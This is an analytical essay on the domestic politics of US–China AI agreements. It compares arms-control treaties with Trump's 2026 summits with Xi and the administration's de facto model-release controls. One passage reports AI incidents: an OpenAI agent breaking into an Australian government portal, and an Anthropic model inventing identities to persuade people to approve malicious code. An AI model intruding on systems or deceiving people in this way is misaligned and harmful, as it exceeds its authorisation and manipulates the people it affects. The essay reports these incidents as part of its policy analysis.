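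President Jimmy Carter, a dove, nearly got such a bargain. In 1979 he signed SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited long-range nuclear weapons. Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator whom colleagues trusted on defence, said he would support it only if military spending rose substantially. He soon asked for increases of at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3%. Carter agreed to about 4% that December, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan two weeks later and he withdrew the treaty from the Senate. Nixon had also promised new weapons when he signed the first SALT agreements in 1972, but his adviser Henry Kissinger said the administration was "determined to do anyway" what it had promised. The Senate approved both of Nixon's agreements by 88 votes to 2.

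Two later treaties are easier to compare because their terms were so similar. In 2002 President George W. Bush agreed with Russia that each country would reduce its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and no senator voted against the treaty. President Barack Obama's New START treaty of 2010 set the limit at 1,550 but counted each bomber as a single warhead, so by some measures it cut less. Obama promised $85 billion over ten years to modernise American nuclear weapons, but Jon Kyl, the Republican whose support he had mainly sought, still refused to back the treaty. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26 after another Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed it.

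An agreement can thus add to the build-up it was meant to limit. The treaty caps one kind of weapon, and the president wins votes for it by spending more on other kinds. Kreps and colleagues point out that a dove may spend more on the military in total than a more moderate president would, even if his treaty makes deeper cuts. Voters are unlikely to notice, since they hear about the treaty and not the side deals. Moscow didn't object to the extra spending in either case.

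Obama accepted that some modernisation was necessary, so not all of the $85 billion was a concession to win ratification. Relations with Russia had also worsened since 2002. Two pairs of treaties are too few to separate these causes, and Kreps and colleagues concede that a senator who distrusts a treaty looks just like one who wants to deny the other party a success.

A president who wanted the Senate to approve limits on the largest AI models might have to promise more money for military AI. If the agreement didn't cover military systems, the two countries could slow their work on chatbots while speeding up their work on weapons. Senators know less about AI than about missiles, so they might look to different endorsers, such as generals or the heads of AI companies. The company heads could ask for looser regulation in return for their endorsement.

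### Reagan and the missile treaty

Ronald Reagan built his political career on opposing communism. In 1976 he challenged President Gerald Ford for the Republican nomination, campaigning partly against détente, the policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union. At his first press conference as president, in 1981, he called détente a "one-way street".

Later that year Reagan offered not to deploy American intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, which threatened the continent. The Soviets refused, and American missiles began to arrive in 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted to end the arms race. In December 1987 the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

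Conservatives attacked Reagan over the treaty. Howard Phillips, who ran a pressure group, the Conservative Caucus, called him "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda", and the group placed newspaper advertisements comparing him to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who appeased Hitler. Several Republicans running to succeed Reagan, including Congressman Jack Kemp, also opposed the treaty.

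These attacks did little damage. Goldfien reports that public approval of Reagan's Soviet policy surged as he began to deal more with Moscow, whereas approval of Carter's had fallen as he sought cooperation. When Gorbachev came to Washington to sign the treaty, about twice as many Americans viewed him favourably as unfavourably, and 60% thought he was different from earlier Soviet leaders. In May 1988 the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, with support from 98% of the Democrats and 91% of the Republicans who voted.

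The polls are consistent with the hawk's advantage, but Carter and Reagan also faced very different Soviet governments. Carter faced one that invaded Afghanistan, while Reagan had Gorbachev as a partner. A dovish American president might also have become more popular by working with Gorbachev.

Verification helped Reagan answer the charge that he was naive. He liked to repeat a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", and the treaty let each side inspect the other's missile bases at short notice and station inspectors outside a missile factory. Reagan could also say that Moscow had accepted his own proposal and agreed to give up more missiles than America. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

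### Why the other leader matters

Gorbachev was a dove, which seems to contradict the idea that hawks are better placed to make peace. Goldfien argues that a leader who doesn't face elections has less need to convince the public, so a dove in that position can pursue the agreement he wants. Gorbachev removed his hard-line foreign minister and didn't feel he had to explain his policy to the people. The best pairing for reconciliation would then be a hawk who answers to voters and a dove who doesn't.

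Goldfien finds the same pairing in the peace between Israel and Egypt. Menachem Begin, the hawkish Israeli prime minister, agreed to return the Sinai Peninsula, and many Israelis concluded that if even he accepted this, there was no alternative. Just before parliament voted on the 1978 Camp David accords, 75% of Israelis supported them. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, faced no competitive elections and went ahead with the agreement even though several of his ministers resigned.

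Goldfien chose two cases in which this pairing made peace, so they can't show how often it fails. Making peace also didn't secure either leader's position. Islamist soldiers who opposed the peace with Israel murdered Sadat in 1981. Hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991, and he lost office that December when his country dissolved. Both men had other enemies and problems, but their fates suggest that an unelected dove has more to fear from soldiers and officials than from public opinion.

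### Does peace make a president popular?

A president might hope that ending a conflict will gain support, not just avoid losing it. Conflict itself is an unreliable way to become popular. In a study described in the LaGrange Daily News article *Do presidents get a public opinion boost from conflict?*, students compared Gallup polls from before and after 19 conflicts between 1989 and 2018. The president's approval rose after ten of them, about as many as would be expected by chance.

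A president who makes peace may keep more support if he can show that he gained something. Trager and Vavreck measured approval after every possible outcome of an imaginary crisis and found it was highest when the other country made a concession, higher even than when the president fought. Voters therefore seem to like winning without a war best.

In another experiment, *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2024) found that in certain conflicts Americans preferred a fair division of whatever the two countries were disputing. Presidents who wanted approval had reason to take risks to avoid getting less than a fair share, but not to demand far more. Aggressive talk by the foreign leader made compromise less popular and war more popular. If Chinese people react as Americans did, an American president who boasts of beating China could make it harder for Xi to compromise.

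Any gain in support from reconciling with a rival probably won't last. Kreps and colleagues note in *No, Trump can’t count on a hawk’s advantage in making peace* (2018) that the rise in Obama's approval after American forces killed Osama bin Laden lasted only a few weeks. An AI agreement would be much less dramatic than bin Laden's death.

### Five conditions for slowing down safely

Leaders with a tough record have the best evidence that they can reconcile with a rival and keep support. Mattes and Weeks isolated the effect of such a record in an experiment, and Senate votes fit this finding. Of the 15 major arms control agreements since 1945 that Kreps and colleagues list, only two never won approval, and Democratic presidents signed both. But nearly all of this evidence is American, and it concerns weapons rather than a technology like AI that people also use at work.

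There is also fairly good evidence that it helps when the rival is seen to reciprocate. China's response changed how people judged the president in Mattes and Weeks's experiment, and visible cuts on both sides helped win support for the INF Treaty, as they had for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. *Deescalating a Trade War* (Quek and Yeung 2026) likewise treats reciprocation as central to ending a conflict. But reciprocity isn't enough to protect a dovish president, who lost support in Mattes and Weeks's experiment even when China was friendly.

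Experiments by Trager and Vavreck and by Gottfried and Trager also suggest that leaders can keep support more easily when they can call the result a win. These experiments concerned crises and disputed goods. A limit on AI training would give voters a less concrete result, and the president would have to persuade them that the absence of an accident was a success.

The evidence that verification helps leaders keep support is mixed. It helped Reagan, but Bush's 2002 treaty passed the Senate unopposed even though its checks were so weak that the Democratic senator John Kerry called it as "flimsy" as any treaty the Senate had considered. New START had a newly negotiated inspection system and barely passed. Senators seem to have cared more about who had signed the treaty and how well the two countries were getting on. Verification probably matters most when trust is low, as it was in the 1980s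 and is between America and China now. Whatever its effect on Senate votes, verification also matters because without it a rival can cheat, and then the president has made a bad deal.

Finally, it helps if opposition leaders don't try to sound tougher than the president. This claim rests on history and is plausible but hard to test. A Republican president has usually been safe from attack by either party, since his own is reluctant to criticise him and Democrats tend to favour arms control. In 1972 Nixon's aide Alexander Haig wrote that the Republican right would be unhappy about the SALT agreements but had "nowhere else to go". Democrats would once have welcomed better relations with a rival, but they may be less supportive when the issue is AI. In September 2026 the Democrat Chuck Schumer accused Trump of helping China win.

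### Why hawks don't always make peace

Hawks may be better at winning domestic support for agreements and still make fewer of them, because they attempt fewer. Suppose a hawk seeks a deal in 20% of the cases where one is possible and wins domestic support 80% of the time, while a dove seeks one in 60% and wins support 40% of the time. The hawk then makes a deal in 16% of cases and the dove in 24%. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, the most hawkish presidents never sign a treaty, because they won't accept even the smallest cuts the rival demands.

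In 2018, when Trump was about to meet the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, Mattes and Weeks thought his hawkish reputation would help him at home. Kreps and colleagues doubted that he was moderate enough to make the concessions a deal would require. Trump and Kim met that June, but their second summit, in 2019, ended without an agreement. Public opinion wasn't the obstacle, so Trump's reputation as a hawk was of little use.

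Party loyalty may also have weakened the advantage. In 1963, 76% of the Republican senators who voted supported Kennedy's treaty limiting nuclear tests. Only 7% supported Bill Clinton's test ban in 1999, and 32% supported New START. Democratic senators backed every Republican president's treaty on the list almost unanimously, but the last of those votes was more than twenty years ago. Many Democratic voters might now oppose an agreement simply because a Republican they dislike signed it, whatever his record on China.

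Most voters won't know the details of an agreement. Shortly before the vote on New START, 83% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had heard little or nothing about it. Their lack of knowledge protects a president from a large public backlash, but it also means the president gets little credit and voters depend on what politicians and experts tell them.

Some experts may hesitate to recommend an agreement with China. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500. Their views on China varied noticeably, but many thought their field suffered from groupthink or "hawkflation". If experts who privately favour a deal keep quiet, a president will struggle to find credible people to endorse it.

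A president can also make an agreement that doesn't need the Senate's approval, as Obama did with Iran over its nuclear programme. He then doesn't have to offer senators concessions for their votes, but he gives the other party no stake in the agreement. Trump withdrew from the Iran agreement in 2018, and Beijing could reasonably fear that an AI agreement made the same way would last only until the next president.

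## Could Trump slow the race without losing support?

In 2026, Trump met Xi three times and agreed to talk about the dangers of AI. His officials also began to influence when American companies could release new models. He did this without visibly losing support or giving up his promise to win. But he accepted no limit that would make American companies develop AI more slowly, so it is still unclear how much support he would lose if he did.

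### The people who asked for a slowdown

The first big appeal came on 28 July, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of creating their successors.

Several incidents made such worries more concrete. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government portal in June. In August the public learned that an Anthropic model had invented identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. Then the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

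In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei argued that stricter rules would require cooperation between America and China, though he also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant power in AI.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The leading companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block training it judged too risky. A company that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

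The waiting period shows why he thinks China has to take part. In May the Commerce Department put the American lead at about eight months. If only American companies waited, three or four waits would use up that lead. If Chinese companies waited too, the lead would stay the same. This calculation is crude because some Chinese companies learn by copying American models, so a delay in America would also slow them down.

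Altman had helped promote the idea of an AI race, and as recently as 2025 his company used it to justify its requests to the White House. Trump didn't soften his promise to win after AI company leaders wanted a slower pace, which suggests that their persuasion was not his only reason for making it.

One possible reason is that the companies' lobbying had changed less than their leaders' tone. That same month, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia urged Congress to drop a bill on tracking exported chips, Roll Call reported. A company can oppose that bill and support limits on training without contradicting itself, but a sceptical official might well wonder how much regulation it wanted. Trump also had other allies in the industry, including investors who had spent the year funding a campaign against strict rules.

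### Trump's answer

Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. China's leaders and state-backed media initially suspected the opposite, calling Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" designed to help America. They can't both have been right about which country would gain from a slowdown, and quite possibly neither government had worked it out.

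On 24 September, hours before he discussed AI with Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep the technology "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interprets the remark as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. That interpretation fits everything else he said that month, although taken literally the remark would mean a freeze.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were trying to shape the rules for their own benefit. Large companies can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than small ones, so they may gain from rules that apply to everyone. But the waiting period would mainly affect companies with the most powerful models, including Anthropic, so a company that only wanted to burden smaller competitors would have little reason to propose it.

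### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. He and Xi Jinping discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing on the subject, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

Both sides still found something to praise. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) advertised "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) said the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries. But the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) reported few major new deals and predicted that future meetings would manage tensions rather than resolve them.

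### Washington in September

Xi's state visit, from 23 to 25 September, produced the first published agreement on AI. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. But neither government had said which incidents were serious enough to justify using it, or what they would have to tell each other.

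The American and Chinese announcements were nearly identical except for the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use his term, but China's announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), used "AI" throughout.

The difference in definitions is harmless while the two countries are only talking, but it could cause problems in an agreement that sets limits. A limit on "super intelligence" could apply to every chatbot or to nothing, depending on whose definition a company used, because superintelligence in the researchers' sense may not exist yet.

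CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. Trump did little to celebrate any of this. The White House released its account late on a Friday night, and ABC News' *Trump-Xi takeaways* (2026) suggested that Trump wasn't sharing any victories he might have won.

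### Shenzhen in November

On 19 November the two men met for about an hour in Shenzhen, during an Asia-Pacific summit. Trump then told NBC that they both favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

But he told the other leaders at the summit that day that, although the technology had "some bad elements", America would oppose attempts to control or stifle it. "We won't allow that to happen, frankly," he said.

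Reporters disagree about one word in that speech. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) says he opposes any form of "robust" regulation. Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist" instead. Euronews' headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), fits the Turkish version better. If Trump objected only to globalist regulation, he could still accept American rules or a bargain with Xi, but he has very little room to accept either if he objected to robust regulation of any kind.

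Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the meeting's most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but it describes no military agreement.

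Even Bessent's account leaves the agreement's scope unclear. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. Later in the interview, he says only that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picks its own target might break the first rule but comply with the second. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

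Joe Biden had obtained a narrower version of this in November 2024, when he and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included the affirmation in its written account of their meeting.

Bessent also insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies needed to stay ahead to defend the country against dangerous Chinese models. The administration reconciled the talks with the promise to win by treating whatever it agreed with China as separate from the race. That works well for rules about who launches an attack, but a limit on how fast companies can develop AI would be much harder to present as separate.

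### Who complained

Senate Democrats attacked Trump for being too soft on China. On 23 September, as Xi's visit began, Chuck Schumer said that Trump "must draw a hard line" and called him the first president to negotiate away America's export controls. Elizabeth Warren objected to letting "tech billionaires" such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang influence the talks. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, said Trump was "giving away the store to China", according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026).

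None of them complained about the AI dialogue or the incident channel. Schumer and Warren were worried about chips, and Wyden about farm exports and rare-earth minerals. They spoke before the two governments published what they had agreed, so they may not have known the details. But newspapers had been discussing a possible hotline for days, and Democrats could easily have attacked it if they had thought voters would dislike it.

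Republicans mostly supported Trump or kept quiet. Senator Steve Daines of Montana praised the summit and called the relationship with China "too big to fail". He also said it was very important for America to keep leading in AI, and saw no contradiction between the two. Other Republican senators blocked a resolution condemning China's intimidation of its critics abroad, although it had support from both parties and had already passed a committee. Its Democratic sponsor, Jeff Merkley, complained that rejecting it during Xi's visit sent the wrong message.

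Some Republicans wanted more pressure on Xi, but they asked for it politely or on other subjects. Seven Republican senators joined three Democrats in asking Trump to press for the release of imprisoned pastors and members of religious minorities. One of the seven was Ted Cruz, who had warned in 2016 about losing AI leadership to China. Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska had written bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee agreed to add them to the annual defence bill. A Republican who disagreed with Trump could support these bills without criticising him by name.

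The mood was worse by late November because, within two weeks, Trump had embraced Xi and then backed Huang's return to Nvidia despite concerns about Chinese espionage. Political Wire's *Trump’s Embrace of Xi and Huang Stuns China Critics* (2026) quotes a New York Times report calling this a "shocking rebuff" to the politicians and officials of both parties who want a Cold War approach to China. Former officials and experts interviewed by the newspaper predicted that Republicans might now challenge him more boldly. However, the critics were at least as angry about Nvidia as about anything Trump had agreed with Xi.

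Polls don't show that the meetings hurt him, though they are too imprecise to rule out a small effect. His approval rating was about a third in both July and September, and the Democratic lead for the House barely moved between polls taken before and after Xi's state visit. By then Trump was so unpopular that he may have had few supporters left who would leave him over China. The evidence is even weaker for the Shenzhen meeting in November, because the midterm defeat and the Nvidia scandal could also have changed his approval around that time.

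Some voters had a direct reason to like the diplomacy, because Trump asked Xi to buy more from American farmers. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said a farm deal could help Trump after Republican losses in agricultural states (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Soybean farmers gain more from a friendly meeting with Xi than from a speech about beating him, so Trump's interests at home don't all favour confrontation.

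### Holding back models without saying so

The clearest change in American policy in 2026 was an executive order Trump signed in June, which had little to do with the summits. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need permission in practice, whatever the order says.

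Trump revoked Biden's safety order on his first day back in office. That order only made companies report on their safety tests, so it is striking that Trump's officials later took finished products off the market. A government doing "whatever it takes" to lead in AI wouldn't normally make one of its best companies withdraw its best models for almost three weeks unless it thought leaving them available was more dangerous than losing the time.

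Using export controls probably helped. They exist to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so officials could hold back an American company without appearing to slow the American side. Doing the same under a law called something like the AI Safety Act would have been much more awkward, even if it had kept the models offline for just as long.

The administration has said little about all this. In early November it was refusing to release information on the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). If Trump had been thinking mainly of voters, he would have publicized stopping two dangerous models a few months before an election, since large majorities told pollsters they wanted independent safety standards and human control over AI. There may be good security reasons to keep the tests secret, but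 secrecy also spared Trump from explaining to investors and AI companies why he was doing something that looked a lot like regulation.

However, these controls don't do what Amodei and the employees asked for. They affect when the public gets a model, not when a company may train it or use it internally. A company that can't release a model can still use it to help design the next one, which is the part that worries the employees most. The controls slow sales, and perhaps misuse, more than they slow the race.

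### Tough enough, or just not giving much away?

Trump's reputation is one of two plausible explanations for why his talks with Xi have lost him so little support. Experiments suggest that voters forgive a hawk for friendly gestures that they would punish in a dove, and Trump kept adding to his tough record while he negotiated. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that, around the May summit, his administration sanctioned Chinese satellite companies and oil refineries over their dealings with Iran, and his science adviser accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI. The Commerce Department tightened chip controls three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

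Republicans' behaviour fits this explanation. According to Ng, Trump hugged Xi on an airport runway and then assured him that nothing could go wrong while the two of them were in charge. Many Republicans would surely have reacted differently if a Democratic president had done the same.

The other explanation is that Trump gave up almost nothing on AI. He agreed to hold talks, open a communication channel, keep humans involved in some military decisions and favour undefined guardrails. No company had to change its plans, and the US military did not publicly give up any weapons. Even voters who completely distrusted him would have struggled to find a concession to object to.

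Biden's record supports this second explanation. His officials held talks with China on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks never became much of an issue in that year's election. His statement with Xi on nuclear weapons also caused little trouble, although it came after the election, when it could no longer affect the result. Biden had no reputation as a hawk, so if he could take these steps without much damage, Trump probably didn't need his tough record to do the same.

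Trump's reputation as a hawk may have protected him from his own party, but it didn't stop Democrats from calling him weak over things he had arguably conceded, such as chips and trade. On AI itself, he conceded so little that there was hardly anything for his reputation to protect him from. This too suggests that the small size of the concessions better explains the calm reaction to the AI talks, while his reputation better explains why Republicans put up with the warmth and the chip sales.

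Trump could also use up his reputation for toughness before he proposes a real limit on AI, since voters may by then remember the hug better than the sanctions.

### What a binding limit would test

A binding limit would have to stop a company or an army from doing something it would otherwise do, and both governments would have to put it in writing. If Trump's reputation protects him, most Republicans would defend such a limit, or at least keep quiet, as they did in September. If he has been safe only because he conceded so little, some of the same Republicans would turn against him, along with the companies and investors who stood to lose money.

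The least politically risky test would be for Trump to publish the military agreement that Bessent described. Autonomous weapons are unpopular, few companies depend on them, and Trump has already publicly supported the principle through Bessent. The wording would be difficult, because officers who were happy with a rule about "major" operations might oppose one that covered every drone.

Amodei's waiting period, applied in both countries, would be much harder for Trump to adopt without losing support. American companies would lose months they could have spent improving their models, and the public would see nothing happen. Unless inspectors could check, voters would have to take the government's word that Chinese companies were waiting too. Any limit on training would also contradict what Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen, at least if he did say "robust". His opponents could play the recording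 to show the contradiction, without having to prove that he had broken his promise to win.

Trump couldn't count on either party. Even if every Democratic senator voted for a treaty to limit AI, he would need around a dozen Republicans to reach two-thirds. The choice would be awkward for Democrats because most of their voters want AI to slow down, but their leaders have spent months calling Trump soft on China, and opposing the treaty would deny an unpopular president a success.

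Trump is better placed than most leaders to withstand angry voters, because he can't run for president again and the midterms are over. He has more reason to fear a fall in share prices, or a rebellion by Republicans who hope to succeed him and don't want to spend 2028 defending a deal with China.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade looks more urgent than AI because their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. Bessent says he is approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view", so he doesn't seem about to announce a limit on American AI.
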